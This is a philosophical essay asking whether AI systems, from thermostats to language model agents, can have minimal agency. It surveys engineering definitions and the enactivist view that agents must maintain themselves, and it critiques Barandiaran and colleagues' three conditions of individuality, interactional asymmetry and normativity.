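# Minimal Agency: Could an AI System Be an Agent Rather Than a Data Processor?

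## What is asked when we ask whether an AI system is an agent

An agent does things, rather than merely having things happen in it. A person acts when she kicks a ball, but not when her leg jerks because a doctor taps her knee. Minimal agency is the least a system must have to count as doing anything at all, and it requires no language, reflection or reasons. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether any AI system has it, partly because they disagree about what "agent" means.

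Five cases help to show what the word "agent" means. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room gets cold and off when it gets warm. An image classifier takes in a photograph and returns a label such as "cat". A bacterium swims towards sugar. A chatbot replies to a message and waits for the next one. A language model agent, told to repair a faulty program, works for hours with software tools, searching the files, editing the code, running the tests, and trying something else when they fail.

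The word "agent" fits the bacterium well, because it moves under its own power, adjusts its course to what it meets, and needs the sugar. It also fits the language model agent fairly well, though it is hard to say what that system needs. The thermostat too alters its surroundings and responds to the change, but it does only one thing, and somebody else sets the dial. The image classifier is the worst fit. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, notes that people do not usually count such systems as agents, because they only predict and categorise. The chatbot is hard to classify. It gives advice, refuses and apologises, which are acts when a person does them, but it produces nothing until somebody types. Chai and Railton deny "intelligent agency" to the early ChatGPT but later grant chatbots a limited agency, as systems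 that answer queries but cannot act on the world directly.

Asking whether an AI system is an agent can mean asking whether it changes its surroundings, whether those changes affect it in turn, how flexible it is, and whether anything is at stake for it. These features occur together in a healthy animal, but a machine can have some without the others, so a definition of "agent" has to specify which ones are required.

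### The engineering definitions

The usual starting point in computer science is Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, they define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through actuators, which may be motors, a screen or a network connection. They describe an agent's behaviour as a function from everything it has perceived so far to its next action. In *Intelligent agents*, lecture slides adapted from the book, Roli writes this function as f: P* → A, where P* is the set of possible input histories and A is the set of actions, and lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. A simple thermostat's function uses only the latest reading, switching the heating on below 19 degrees and off otherwise.

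But an image classifier also has such a function, from photographs to labels, and so does a pocket calculator, which displays "4" after someone keys in "2 + 2 =". Russell and Norvig themselves concede that one could view the calculator as an agent, but say that doing so would hardly help anyone understand it. They add that they mean the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of sorting the world into agents and non-agents. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, the philosopher Hong Yu Wong (2025) complains that the textbook rests on an "entirely undefended premise", namely that artificial systems are agents. That is a little harsh on Russell and Norvig, given their disclaimer. The complaint is fair against anyone who takes the word from the textbook, where it implies little, and uses it in claims about what AI systems do on their own account.

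Other definitions from the 1990s add conditions to this one. In 1995, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab required that autonomous agents inhabit a complex, changing environment and that by sensing and acting there they "realize a set of goals or tasks for which they are designed". Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed ten definitions then in use, including hers, and were not sure that hers excludes even a payroll program. They were more definite that every program is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting.

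Franklin and Graesser's own proposal is that an autonomous agent is a system that belongs to an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and whose actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails this last condition because its output normally has no effect on its next input. It also runs once and then lies idle until somebody calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that monitored a person's typing and made corrections as she went might pass. Of the five cases, the image classifier fails the last condition because the label it gives one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. The language model agent clearly passes, since it tests the same code it edits. The chatbot is hard to place because its replies affect the next message only through the person, and nothing runs between messages.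 The thermostat and the bacterium both pass. Franklin and Graesser accept these two results, and admit that so wide a class is probably of little use without further conditions.

These definitions leave their key words unexplained. They don't settle whether the metal strip in a thermostat perceives the cold or just bends, or what is missing if displaying a "4" is not an action. "Own agenda" is perhaps the least explained phrase. Franklin and Graesser allow that another agent may have designed the goals in, so "own" adds nothing, because a thermostat's own agenda is whatever its manufacturer and the householder wanted from it.

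The word "autonomous" is not much help either. Many engineers use it for any system that works unsupervised. Russell and Norvig define it more precisely, saying that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it perceives. Their example is the female sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and comes out to fetch it. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of interventions. By Russell and Norvig's measure, a vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt will turn up is more autonomous than the wasp. Such learning may well matter to agency, but few biologists would conclude that the vacuum cleaner has the better claim to be an agent.

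### Acting for reasons

Philosophers mostly start with adult human beings. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry presents as standard, to act is to do something intentionally, and it is intentional because the agent's mental states cause it. Suppose a woman opens a window because she wants fresh air and believes that opening it will let some in. On this account, which is roughly Donald Davidson's, the want and the belief together cause her arm to move. In 1957 Elizabeth Anscombe, who did not think of reasons as causes, proposed that an action is intentional if the agent can answer the question "Why?" from her own point of view. The woman can do this, but someone whose arm twitches in her sleep cannot.

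This is a good account of what people do when they act deliberately, but as an account of agency in general it is very demanding. Wong notes that on this picture human beings are the only genuine agents, since only they have the faculty of reason, and that until recently the prevailing opinion among philosophers went further, holding that action requires reasons and reasons require language. An eight-month-old reaching for a rattle can't say why she is doing it, and neither can a bat chasing a moth. Yet it would be strange to conclude that the reaching and the chasing merely happen to them, like the jerk of a knee. A defender could reply that infants and bats have beliefs and desires without words for them. That is plausible enough for bats, but it stops being plausible somewhere between bats and bacteria.

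The Stanford entry allows that beings incapable of intentional action seem to show genuine agency. Tyler Burge, in work that Wong discusses, describes this more primitive agency as coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that issues from its central capacities and not merely from one of its parts. He thinks that some single-celled organisms are capable of it. A knee-jerk reflex does not count, because the leg kicks without the person doing anything. Minimal agency is roughly of this primitive kind, and the problem is to find a principled definition that includes infants but excludes pocket calculators.

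One argument that AI systems do not act is that actions require reasons, having reasons requires understanding, and AI systems understand nothing. This argument looks decisive unless there is agency without reasons, as Burge holds. In that case, the conclusion does not follow even if AI systems understand nothing. It is also hard to show that an AI system does act for reasons. A chatbot, unlike an infant, will answer "Why?" at any length, but nobody can tell from reading the answer whether it describes anything that actually led to the output.

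### Being about something

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about, or directed at, something. This is broader than acting on purpose. The belief that rain is coming is about rain, and a desire for sugar is directed at sugar.

A map of Lisbon is about Lisbon only because somebody drew it to stand for the city and other people read it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A traveller's belief that the station is by the river has original intentionality, because it is about the station whether or not anyone interprets her. A thermometer is a subtler case than a map, since its liquid rises with the heat whether or not anyone is looking. But if it reads 25 in a room at 20 degrees, nothing has gone wrong physically, and the reading is wrong only according to the scale its maker printed on the glass.

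John Searle suggested in 1980 that AI has only derived intentionality. If he was right, a chatbot's sentence about Lisbon is about Lisbon in the way a map of Lisbon is. The same point applies to agency, because a goal is something a system is directed at. If 19 degrees is a thermostat's goal only because the person who set it sees it that way, the thermostat's pursuit of that goal is also derived, which raises the question of what could give a system a goal of its own. Some philosophers answer that agency and original intentionality both come from the way living things keep themselves going.

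### From language model to language model agent

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings developers adjust until it is good at predicting how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. To make a chatbot such as ChatGPT, developers train the network further by supervised learning, in which each input comes with the correct output, and by reinforcement learning, in which people's ratings of its replies serve as reward. To make an agent, they put the model in a loop where certain outputs count as commands, such as to search the web, open a file, or run code. A program carries out each command and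 adds the result to the text that the model processes next, along with the task and any stored notes that serve as memory. In Chai and Railton's example, someone asks an agent to buy a cinema ticket. Without further prompting, the agent might look up showings and reviews, take account of what the user has liked before, and buy the ticket. The agent may use the same network as the chatbot and differ in what the surrounding software does with the network's outputs and what it returns to the network.

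### The dispute in 2026

IVADO, a Canadian research consortium, asked philosophers and AI researchers about AI agency at a symposium on 22 May 2026. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) summarises their answers. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, thought that much of the disagreement comes from poor translation between the two fields, and that researchers in each should spell out what they are measuring. She saw agency as a matter of degree and counted long-term planning and direct impact on the world among its signs. The philosopher Jeff Sebo wanted to stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents and distinguished three kinds of agency instead. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs and desires, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on and revise them.

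Chai and Railton take a similar approach. They list seven capacities, including representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning, learning from error, and doing all this without outside control, and they treat an agent as a profile of scores on these capacities. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle has low scores, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call either one an agent, as long as we keep in mind the limits of its profile.

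Treating agency as a matter of degree clears up much of the confusion but does not settle the dispute. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, told the symposium that large language models are not agents in any meaningful sense, because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in linguistic data. Xabier Barandiaran, of the University of the Basque Country, argued that they are not agents because they do not maintain themselves and nothing matters to them. He offered three conditions for agency that living organisms meet and, in his view, current AI does not. Hattiangadi's objection, even if it is correct, leaves room for minimal agency on Sebo's scheme, since a bacterium presumably has no beliefs either. Barandiaran, however, denies that current AI has even minimal agency.

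The participants came closest to agreement that people assign current AI systems their goals, but they differed over how much this matters. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, also a philosopher, took the pursuit of one's own ends to be part of what agency means. Sebo warned against holding machines to a stricter standard than people, who did not choose their biology or their upbringing. That warning is a good one, but it does not remove the worry that an AI system's goals may not be its own. An animal does not choose to be hungry, but it suffers if it fails to eat, whereas if a language model agent fails to repair a program, the user is left with the broken program.

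### Two questions and two kinds of evidence

Wong separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The problem of action is whether a system does something or it merely happens to the system. The problem of agenthood is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have worked almost entirely on the problem of action because their standard example is a healthy adult, and nobody doubts that healthy adults are agents. Whether infants, bacteria and AI systems are agents is in question, so for them the problem of agenthood has to come first. Wong gives the example of an artificial system that produces one output through learning and another through a circuit glitch. Being able to distinguish these outputs does not show that the learned one is an action, just as being able to distinguish a working calculator from a broken one does not show that calculators act. Wong admits that the priority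 of agenthood is not absolute, because judging whether something is an agent requires some idea of which of its behaviours would be actions.

He then describes two approaches to this question. In the architectural approach, we study systems that everyone accepts as agents, as a physiologist would, to find out what in their internal organisation makes action possible, and then look for the same thing in other systems. This approach includes Burge's central capacities, biological accounts that tie agency to the organisation of living things, and the reasons-based view, on which the crucial component is the faculty of reason. In the behavioural approach, we can only watch a system and interact with it, much as a field biologist does with an unknown species. One example is Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. Another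 is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system counts as having beliefs and desires if treating it that way reveals patterns in its behaviour that an observer would otherwise miss.

Architectural accounts of agency tend to be chauvinist. They start from human reason or animal nervous systems, and Wong thinks nobody has shown that a different architecture could not support agency. Behavioural accounts tend to count too many things as agents. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers moving geometrical figures, which the viewers readily described as agents. Wong adds that if investigators found no plausible architecture behind some impressive behaviour, they would surely withdraw the attribution of agency. A follower of Dennett might refuse, because on that view agency consists only in patterns of behaviour. But if the tireless coding agent turned out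 to be replaying a recording that happened to suit the task, most people would stop saying that it had repaired anything, and that counts in Wong's favour.

His own discussion of ChatGPT shows how quickly behavioural evidence can become outdated. He was doubtful partly because it performed poorly on abstraction puzzles, including the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), but later models have done much better on the original version of that test. He also argued that nobody understood how the architecture of such systems produces their apparent competence. That argument has lasted better, because a high score does not explain how the competence arises.

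Wong concludes that the two kinds of evidence have to go together, which suggests an order for considering them. Living cells come first, since on several accounts they are the simplest agents and biologists know a great deal about how they work. Next come simulations and robots that copy part of a cell's organisation, then mathematical measures that might apply to both cells and machines, and then the inner workings of language models. The behaviour of AI agents is best left until last, because it is where we are most tempted to see an agent.

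## The argument that agents must maintain themselves

On the self-maintenance account, an agent must be a system that sustains itself and acts in ways that help to sustain it. A cat lasts only as long as it keeps breathing, eating and replacing its own tissue, whereas a statue can stand for centuries if nothing disturbs the stone. Barandiaran's claim at the 2026 symposium that language models are not agents is based on this account. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) turned the account into a definition detailed enough to apply to particular cases.

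### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Hans Jonas set out part of the idea in 1968. If a man replaces the handle of his axe and then, over the years, its head, whether he still has the same axe depends on what he and other people are willing to call it. In Jonas's terms, people accord an artefact its identity. They need identities of their own to do this, since somebody has to remember the axe from one year to the next. An organism also replaces its material, but its own metabolism keeps it one individual. Jonas described an organism's identity as "owned by, not loaned to its subject", in a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote.

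In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave a more exact account of how a cell does this. They called the process autopoiesis, or self-production. Unlike a car factory, which makes cars, a cell mainly makes itself. Chemical reactions inside the cell make the molecules that the reactions need, as well as the membrane that keeps those molecules from drifting apart. Without the membrane, the reactions would stop.

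In 2000, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman connected this organisation with agency by proposing that something is an agent if it can act "on its own behalf" in its surroundings. He was particularly interested in energy. Burning fuel drives a piston only because a cylinder confines the hot gas, and it takes work to build a cylinder. An engine relies on somebody else to do that work, but a cell uses some of the energy it captures to build the structures that channel the next supply. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, thinks that these "work-constraint cycles" allow us to speak of effort that comes from the organism itself. Also in 2000, the philosophers Christensen and Hooker defined agents as entities whose dealings with their environment are goal-directed and subject to norms, and also traced agency to the self-sustaining organisation of living things.

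Autopoiesis alone gives little basis for saying that a living system is doing better or worse. A cell either keeps producing itself or stops, and as long as it keeps going it counts as a success, even if it is close to bursting. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate itself in relation to its viability conditions, the limits within which it can continue to exist. An adaptive cell responds to rising pressure before its membrane gives way. Di Paolo described an action as having phases: the system senses that things are getting worse, a corrective mechanism starts up, the trend reverses, and the mechanism switches off. He belongs to the school of enactivism, which explains mind by an organism's activity in its environment and not by internal processing alone. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe the main developments in this branch of enactivism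 as extensions of the theory of autopoiesis, or perhaps even departures from it.

### Individuality and the regress argument

Barandiaran and colleagues begin with a description they expect to be uncontroversial, that agency involves at least a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they draw three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

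Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its environment by its own activity. We can call a table, a lamp, a pen and a computer a "workplace", but nothing about these objects separates them from the rest of the office. Gravity holds the planets together, and hooks and gears hold a clock together, but in the paper's view somebody still has to decide what counts as part of the clock by thinking about what clocks are for. The same goes for robots, which engineers call agents because the parts move around together and the whole does something its designers find useful.

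The objection to relying on an observer to draw the line is that it leads to a regress. The observer is herself an agent, so she must be an individual. If her individuality depended on a second observer, the second would need a third, and so on. The regress stops only if some agents are individuals without anybody's help, as living organisms seem to be.

If this argument is sound, it shows that at least one agent must be an individual in its own right, but the paper needs to show that every agent must be. A roboticist could define her robot's boundary, and the regress would end with her, because her metabolism makes her an individual. Similarly, people can buy things with borrowed money, even though not all money can come from lenders who have borrowed it themselves.

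There is a better reason for wanting agents to have boundaries of their own. Suppose it is up to us whether a robot's charging dock is part of the robot. Then it is partly up to us whether the robot went somewhere or only rearranged itself, and one would hope that what a system does is not a matter of our choosing. (Some critics reply that the boundary of a cell depends on an observer's choices too.)

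### Interactional asymmetry

A bacterium and the water around it physically change each other, so we need some reason to say that the bacterium acts and the water doesn't.

An agent seems able to act without supplying most of the energy. When a bird glides towards a target, the wind supplies most of the energy and the bird steers with slight movements of its wings, yet gliding there is surely something the bird does. This counts against the suggestion, which Kauffman's work encourages, that what makes something an action is that the agent supplies the energy. The suggestion fits a cell, which spends energy when it pumps ions out through its membrane, whereas bursting when water rushes in is something that happens to it. But it also implies that a bird acts when it flaps and stops acting when it glides.

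Another suggestion, based on statistics, is that a system may be the source of changes outside it if changes inside it reliably come first and help to predict them. The usual measures assume that the statistical pattern stays stable over time and that the interactions are not too non-linear, and many real systems violate both assumptions. Barandiaran and colleagues also offer a counterexample in which one man dives off a cliff into the sea and another falls off it. Only the dive is an action, but gravity and air resistance govern both bodies in much the same way on the way down. The physical difference lies mostly in the split second before, and a statistical measure would probably miss it without a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls.

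Their own proposal is weaker than either of these. An agent need not supply the energy or dominate the course of events, but it must be able to modulate the interaction, which means changing some of the conditions under which the interaction takes place. They write this as three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p ∈ Q

S is the state of the agent, such as the position of a diver's limbs, and E is the state of the environment. dS/dt and dE/dt are the rates at which those states change over time, t. The rules F and G determine these rates, and each depends on both S and E, so the first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. Q is the set of conditions and constraints under which the rules operate, some of them inside the agent or the environment. For the diver, Q includes the pull of gravity, the height of the cliff and the contact between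 his feet and the rock.

In the third equation, p stands for the conditions within Q that the agent can alter, Δp is a change in them, and H is the rule that determines this change. The asymmetry is that H depends on S but not on E. The subscript T is the interval during which the rule applies, since agents do not modulate their interactions all the time.

Before the dive, the rock holds the diver up. For a fraction of a second (T), his leg muscles change his state (S), and as a result his feet leave the rock (Δp). F and G now operate in free fall. Gravity is in Q but not in p, because he cannot change it. The same push in the middle of a field would have produced only a hop, so the effect of a modulation depends on the rest of Q. If the other man fell because the edge crumbled, he also lost contact with the rock, but his own state did not cause the change. The gliding bird also meets the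 condition, because it can change where the same wind carries it by adjusting the angle of its wings.

These equations describe modulation well enough, but they are less useful for detecting it. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a parameter of the interaction or as another variable. If a modeller included the bird's wing angle in S, the third equation would have nothing left to describe. They point out that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, are hard to treat as ordinary variables, but they call their account of asymmetry incomplete. The account also does little to separate organisms from machines. When the metal strip in a thermostat bends and closes a circuit, the thermostat's own state changes whether heat flows into the room. So if current machines are not agents, it must be because they lack individuality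 or norms.

### How norms are supposed to follow from precariousness

A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease comes from the person's own body, but it is not something she does. According to the paper, this is because the tremor is not subject to any goal or norm of hers. Actions can succeed or fail. A planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, so if it is not where an astronomer predicted, the prediction was wrong.

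For Barandiaran and colleagues, the norm for whether a system is doing well has to come from the system itself, not from an outsider such as a householder judging her thermostat. They find the source of this norm in precariousness, the fact that a system's processes stop unless the system keeps doing something.

Barandiaran illustrates this with a schematic cell that contains three kinds of molecule, A, B and C:

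A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

A turns into B and gives off waste, W. B turns into C and releases M, which becomes part of the membrane. C combines with food, F, from outside to make two molecules of A, which restart the cycle. If B produces M too slowly, the membrane decays faster than new material arrives, and the cell falls apart. If the membrane lets in food too fast, the cell bursts, and if it lets in food too slowly, the cycle runs down. Each of these rates must therefore stay within a range that follows from how the reactions depend on one another, rather than from anyone's choice.

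The argument is that the cell exists only while its reactions continue, and they continue only if the cell does certain things. So whatever the cell is actually doing, there is something it "ought to do", as the 2009 paper puts it, for the sake of its own existence and not for an observer's sake. Jonas even said that "to be" is the intrinsic goal of metabolism.

On this view, sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever anybody thinks. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for relating to one's surroundings as good or bad for oneself. They think agency and original intentionality have the same source because, if sugar matters to the bacterium, the bacterium's movement can be directed at sugar without anyone interpreting it that way.

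### The five cases

Barandiaran and colleagues apply their three conditions to five cases.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source of the interaction? | Does the interaction answer to its own norms? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
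| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas fails because only the container keeps it in one place. In passive osmosis, water crosses the cell's membrane without the cell driving or directing it, so the cell has not acted, even though the water may bring it closer to the balance it needs. Similarly, the kitten needs to stay warm, but its mother does the warming. A patient on an operating table is another example. The bacterium passes because it powers and regulates its own swimming, which brings in the food that keeps its metabolism going.

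The verdicts are sensible, and the kitten example shows that benefiting from something is different from doing it. But the verdicts give little support to self-maintenance in particular, because a rival definition that required only flexible, goal-directed movement would produce the same five. To distinguish the two definitions, we need something that pursues goals without maintaining itself, and machines are the obvious candidates. The paper's introduction raises the question of whether a Khepera, a small wheeled research robot, is an agent, but the table includes no machines.

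### The definition, clause by clause

The three conditions are a test for agency. The paper also offers what its authors call a generative definition, meaning a description of the kind of organisation that would produce all three. In paraphrase, a system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if:

1. S is an open autonomous system in E.
   - 1.1. S is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down if it were isolated.
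   - 1.2. E consists of the processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects.
   - 1.3. S depends on certain conditions, which its own organisation specifies and which depend in turn on E.
2. S modulates C adaptively.
   - 2.1. To modulate C is to alter the constraints on the interaction between S and E, in a way that depends on S.
   - 2.2. The modulation is adaptive if the change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

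The opening words make agency relative to a coupling, a particular way of interacting with the environment. A bacterium is an agent with respect to its swimming but not to passive osmosis. This helps with Wong's two problems. Clause 1 addresses agenthood by specifying what sort of thing can act, and clause 2 addresses action by specifying which of its interactions count as acts.

Clause 1.1 is meant to determine where a system ends without relying on an observer, by identifying processes that depend on one another. The sun is not part of a plant, because the plant depends on sunlight but does nothing to sustain the sun. Clauses 1.1 and 1.3 together are meant to provide norms, because they imply that some changes would destroy the network. Clause 2 provides the asymmetry. Barandiaran and colleagues think the definition also implies, without stating it, that the system as a whole must do the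 regulating. A built-in controller that followed a fixed rule regardless of the state of the rest of the system would be more like an outside constraint.

They conclude that life is sufficient for agency, at least for living things in conditions that require some regulation of their surroundings. But they do not think it is necessary. The processes in clause 1.1 need not be chemical, and could be patterns of brain activity or self-sustaining habits. So the definition does not rule out artificial agents, even ones without a metabolism.

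### A candle flame and a robot vacuum cleaner

Neither a flame nor a household robot is alive, but each has something that the definition asks for.

In a burning candle, heat melts the wax, the wick draws it up, more heat turns it to vapour, and the vapour burns and gives off heat. The hot gas rises and draws in fresh air. Each process depends on another, enables another, and would soon stop without the others, so the flame seems to satisfy clause 1.1. The air and the solid wax belong to the flame's environment (clause 1.2), and the flame depends on them (clause 1.3).

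The flame fails clause 2, although the wording leaves some room for doubt. By melting wax, it changes its own fuel supply, which helps keep it burning. But if the air runs short, the flame dims and does nothing to bring in more. Barandiaran and colleagues explain that an agent's interactions must compensate for deviations from its norms. If that is what "adaptive" means in clause 2.2, the flame is not adaptive. Barandiaran has a similar view of tornadoes. He grants them a rudimentary kind of self, but a tornado disappears when the weather changes and can do nothing to survive.

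A robot vacuum cleaner that recharges itself appears to pass clause 2 but fails clause 1.1. When its battery runs low, it stops cleaning and drives to its dock, which changes how it interacts with the room and keeps it running. But its motor, battery and casing do not keep one another in existence. After a year in a cupboard, it would be much the same machine and would probably work again once charged, whereas a cat would not recover if its metabolism stopped for a year.

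An engineer might object that the vacuum cleaner may satisfy clause 1.1, read literally, because the clause is about processes and not parts. The wheels turn only if current flows, current flows only if the battery has some charge, the battery recharges only if the machine reaches the dock, and the machine reaches the dock only if the wheels turn. Each of these processes depends on another and would run down without it. We could exclude the vacuum cleaner by requiring the processes to build or repair the structures they run on, as a cell's do. But that would bring us back to something close to autopoiesis, and it would be hard to see how habits or patterns of brain activity could qualify, as the 2009 paper says they might.

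The vacuum cleaner might also be excluded because its manufacturer decided how low the battery should get before the machine turns back. A controller that always applies that threshold looks like the fixed rule that counts as an outside constraint. This is a reasonable ground, but it might also exclude some animal behaviour. Barandiaran and colleagues are unsure how to treat reflexes, which help the organism but can operate independently of the rest of it. Barandiaran adds that robots need people to design them and keep them in existence. Needing others to stay in existence cannot be decisive, since a kitten also needs its mother to survive.

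### Does "needs" imply "ought"?

If a cell will burst unless it pumps out ions, then it ought to pump them out in the sense that it must do so to survive. But things that have no norms also have requirements of this kind. A slope must be steep enough for an avalanche to reach the village, and nobody concludes that the slope ought to be steep. We therefore need a reason to treat survival as the standard by which a cell succeeds or fails, rather than another of its effects, such as warming its surroundings.

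A defender can say that survival differs from many of the cell's other effects. The cell is pumping now only because its earlier pumping, along with much else, kept it in existence. Most of the heat it has lost to its surroundings did not help to do that. This is a fairly good reason for singling out survival, and it doesn't depend on anybody's interests.

But it also applies to the flame, which is melting wax now only because the heat it produced earlier kept it alight. If clause 1 is enough for norms, as the 2009 paper maintains, then the flame has norms too, and a draught that blows it out is bad for it. Most people would call that a figure of speech. A defender could follow Di Paolo and reserve norms for systems that respond to how well they are doing. That excludes the flame, but it makes norms depend on clause 2 as well as clause 1. It also raises the question, which Barandiaran and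 colleagues leave open, of how a system can be sensitive to norms that arise from its organisation as a whole.

In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett argues that enactivists define value and normativity in a problematically ambiguous way. The phrase "good for the cell" can mean either that something helps the cell persist or that persisting matters to the cell. The derivation from precariousness supports the first claim but does not establish the second. The first may be enough for minimal agency, since it gives the interaction a standard of success that no outsider supplied. But when Barandiaran told the symposium that nothing matters to current AI systems, he presumably meant more than that nothing helps them persist, since electricity and maintenance help a data centre persist.

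Perhaps an agent can have goals without there being anything it ought to do. Barandiaran quotes the philosopher Denis Walsh, who distinguishes goal-directed systems from mechanisms by what changes when conditions vary. A mechanism produces a different effect, while a goal-directed system pursues the same goal by different means. For example, a bacterium takes a different path when the sugar is somewhere else. This lets us identify goals without settling what a cell ought to do. It is much less useful as an argument against machines being agents, because a robot vacuum cleaner also takes a different route to its dock when somebody moves the sofa.

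Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti argue in *A minimalist account of agency in physics* that the 2009 conditions are not minimal enough, and that the norms in particular are too demanding. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment in a way that informs its later interactions, and they take this use of stored information to be all the normativity an agent needs. They accept that even a single electron might in principle qualify, because it has both a position and a spin and could sort its interactions by them, though they concede that this is counterintuitive. The electron example suggests that norms so easy to meet do not tell us much about agency.

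### Actions that do not sustain the agent

People often do things that harm them. A smoker lights a cigarette, a hunger striker refuses food, and a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his friends. These are clear examples of action, but none of them seems to meet clause 2.2's requirement that an action help sustain the agent.

Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that, under the clause, the change only has to help maintain some of the system's processes. They think that most natural agents are autonomous on several levels, including metabolism, brain activity and social life. Lighting a cigarette helps maintain the habit of smoking, and refusing food may help maintain the striker's identity as a member of a movement. This reply is less convincing for the soldier, because nothing of him is left to maintain after the explosion. It also makes the clause very easy to satisfy. If an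 abnormal brain rhythm counted as one of a person's processes, and her tremor helped keep that rhythm going, even the tremor would satisfy the clause.

The definition also leaves no room for failed actions by simple organisms. Suppose that a bacterium swims towards a chemical that triggers its food receptors but does not nourish it. This swimming does nothing to maintain the bacterium, so under clause 2.2 it is not adaptive and the bacterium is not acting. But norms were supposed to be standards that an agent can fail to meet. The obvious repair is to require only that changes of this kind usually help to sustain the system. The definition would then need to specify the conditions under which they usually help, and a natural answer would be those in which the organism has lived, or perhaps those in which its ancestors lived.

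This repair does not help with the Pacific salmon, which swims up a river, spawns and dies. Spawning is almost always fatal, so we cannot treat it as a normally useful activity that has gone wrong. Evolutionary biologists have a simple explanation: salmon that spawned left descendants. But that makes reproduction the standard of success rather than self-maintenance, and Barandiaran and colleagues wanted an account of agency that did not reduce it to the "selfishness" of replicating molecules.

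The best reply may be to weaken clause 2. We could say that a salmon is an agent because it regulates itself in many ways as it swims upstream, and that once something is an agent, it can also do things that don't help it survive. This is plausible, and it also explains how the soldier can be an agent. But agency would then no longer depend on what each interaction contributes, and we would need another way to distinguish the salmon's actions from its twitches. The main argument against machines would still hold, because a machine that never maintains itself would fail clause 1.

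### Ordinary usage and organisms

Barandiaran and colleagues base their three conditions on how people use words such as "agent" and "action". They say they find it very hard to conceive of a system that meets all three and is not an agent. But that supports only the claim that the conditions are sufficient. Whether machines are agents depends on whether the conditions are necessary, and ordinary usage gives less support for that claim.

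Their opening description probably fits ordinary usage, but the individuality and normativity conditions demand much more. The description mentions a system that is distinguishable from its environment, while the individuality condition requires a system that distinguishes itself. It also mentions "certain goals or norms", while the normativity condition requires norms that come from the system, or that it has at least made its own. One of the definitions that the paper surveys, by the robotics researcher Randall Beer, explicitly allows an agent to pursue "internal or external goals". A travel agent, for example, books holidays that she has no wish to take. One could answer that she does it to earn a living, so her own needs are involved, and that a booking website has no such needs. This is a real difference, but it doesn't follow that people who say the website booked the flight are misusing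 the language.

A scientific definition can reasonably depart from ordinary usage. Many people called whales fish, but biologists classed them as mammals because they breathe air and suckle their young, and because this grouping explains more about them. Barandiaran and colleagues do not expect their definition to fit every legitimate use of the word, and they expect to revise it as experiments and models improve. They also conclude from it that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that somebody else has fixed. That would exclude a great deal of AI. The case for excluding it would be much stronger if self-maintenance explained something about how systems behave that goal-directedness alone does not.

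## Engaging with a world and processing information

Enactivists think that self-maintenance explains original intentionality and that goal-directed behaviour alone does not. If they are right, a swimming bacterium has original intentionality, but a chatbot that can discuss the chemistry of sugar at length does not.

### Sugar as a molecule and sugar as food

Their standard example is a bacterium swimming toward a higher concentration of sugar in water. As the philosopher Evan Thompson describes in *Life and mind* (2004), the cell tumbles about until it happens to point in a direction where its receptors pick up more sugar, then swims forward by rotating its flagella like a propeller. The cell's movement and sensing depend on each other.

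A chemist can describe a sucrose molecule completely without mentioning food. Sucrose is food for a bacterium only if the bacterium has the enzymes to metabolize it. Francisco Varela called this the "surplus of significance" that an organism's world has over the physical and chemical environment.

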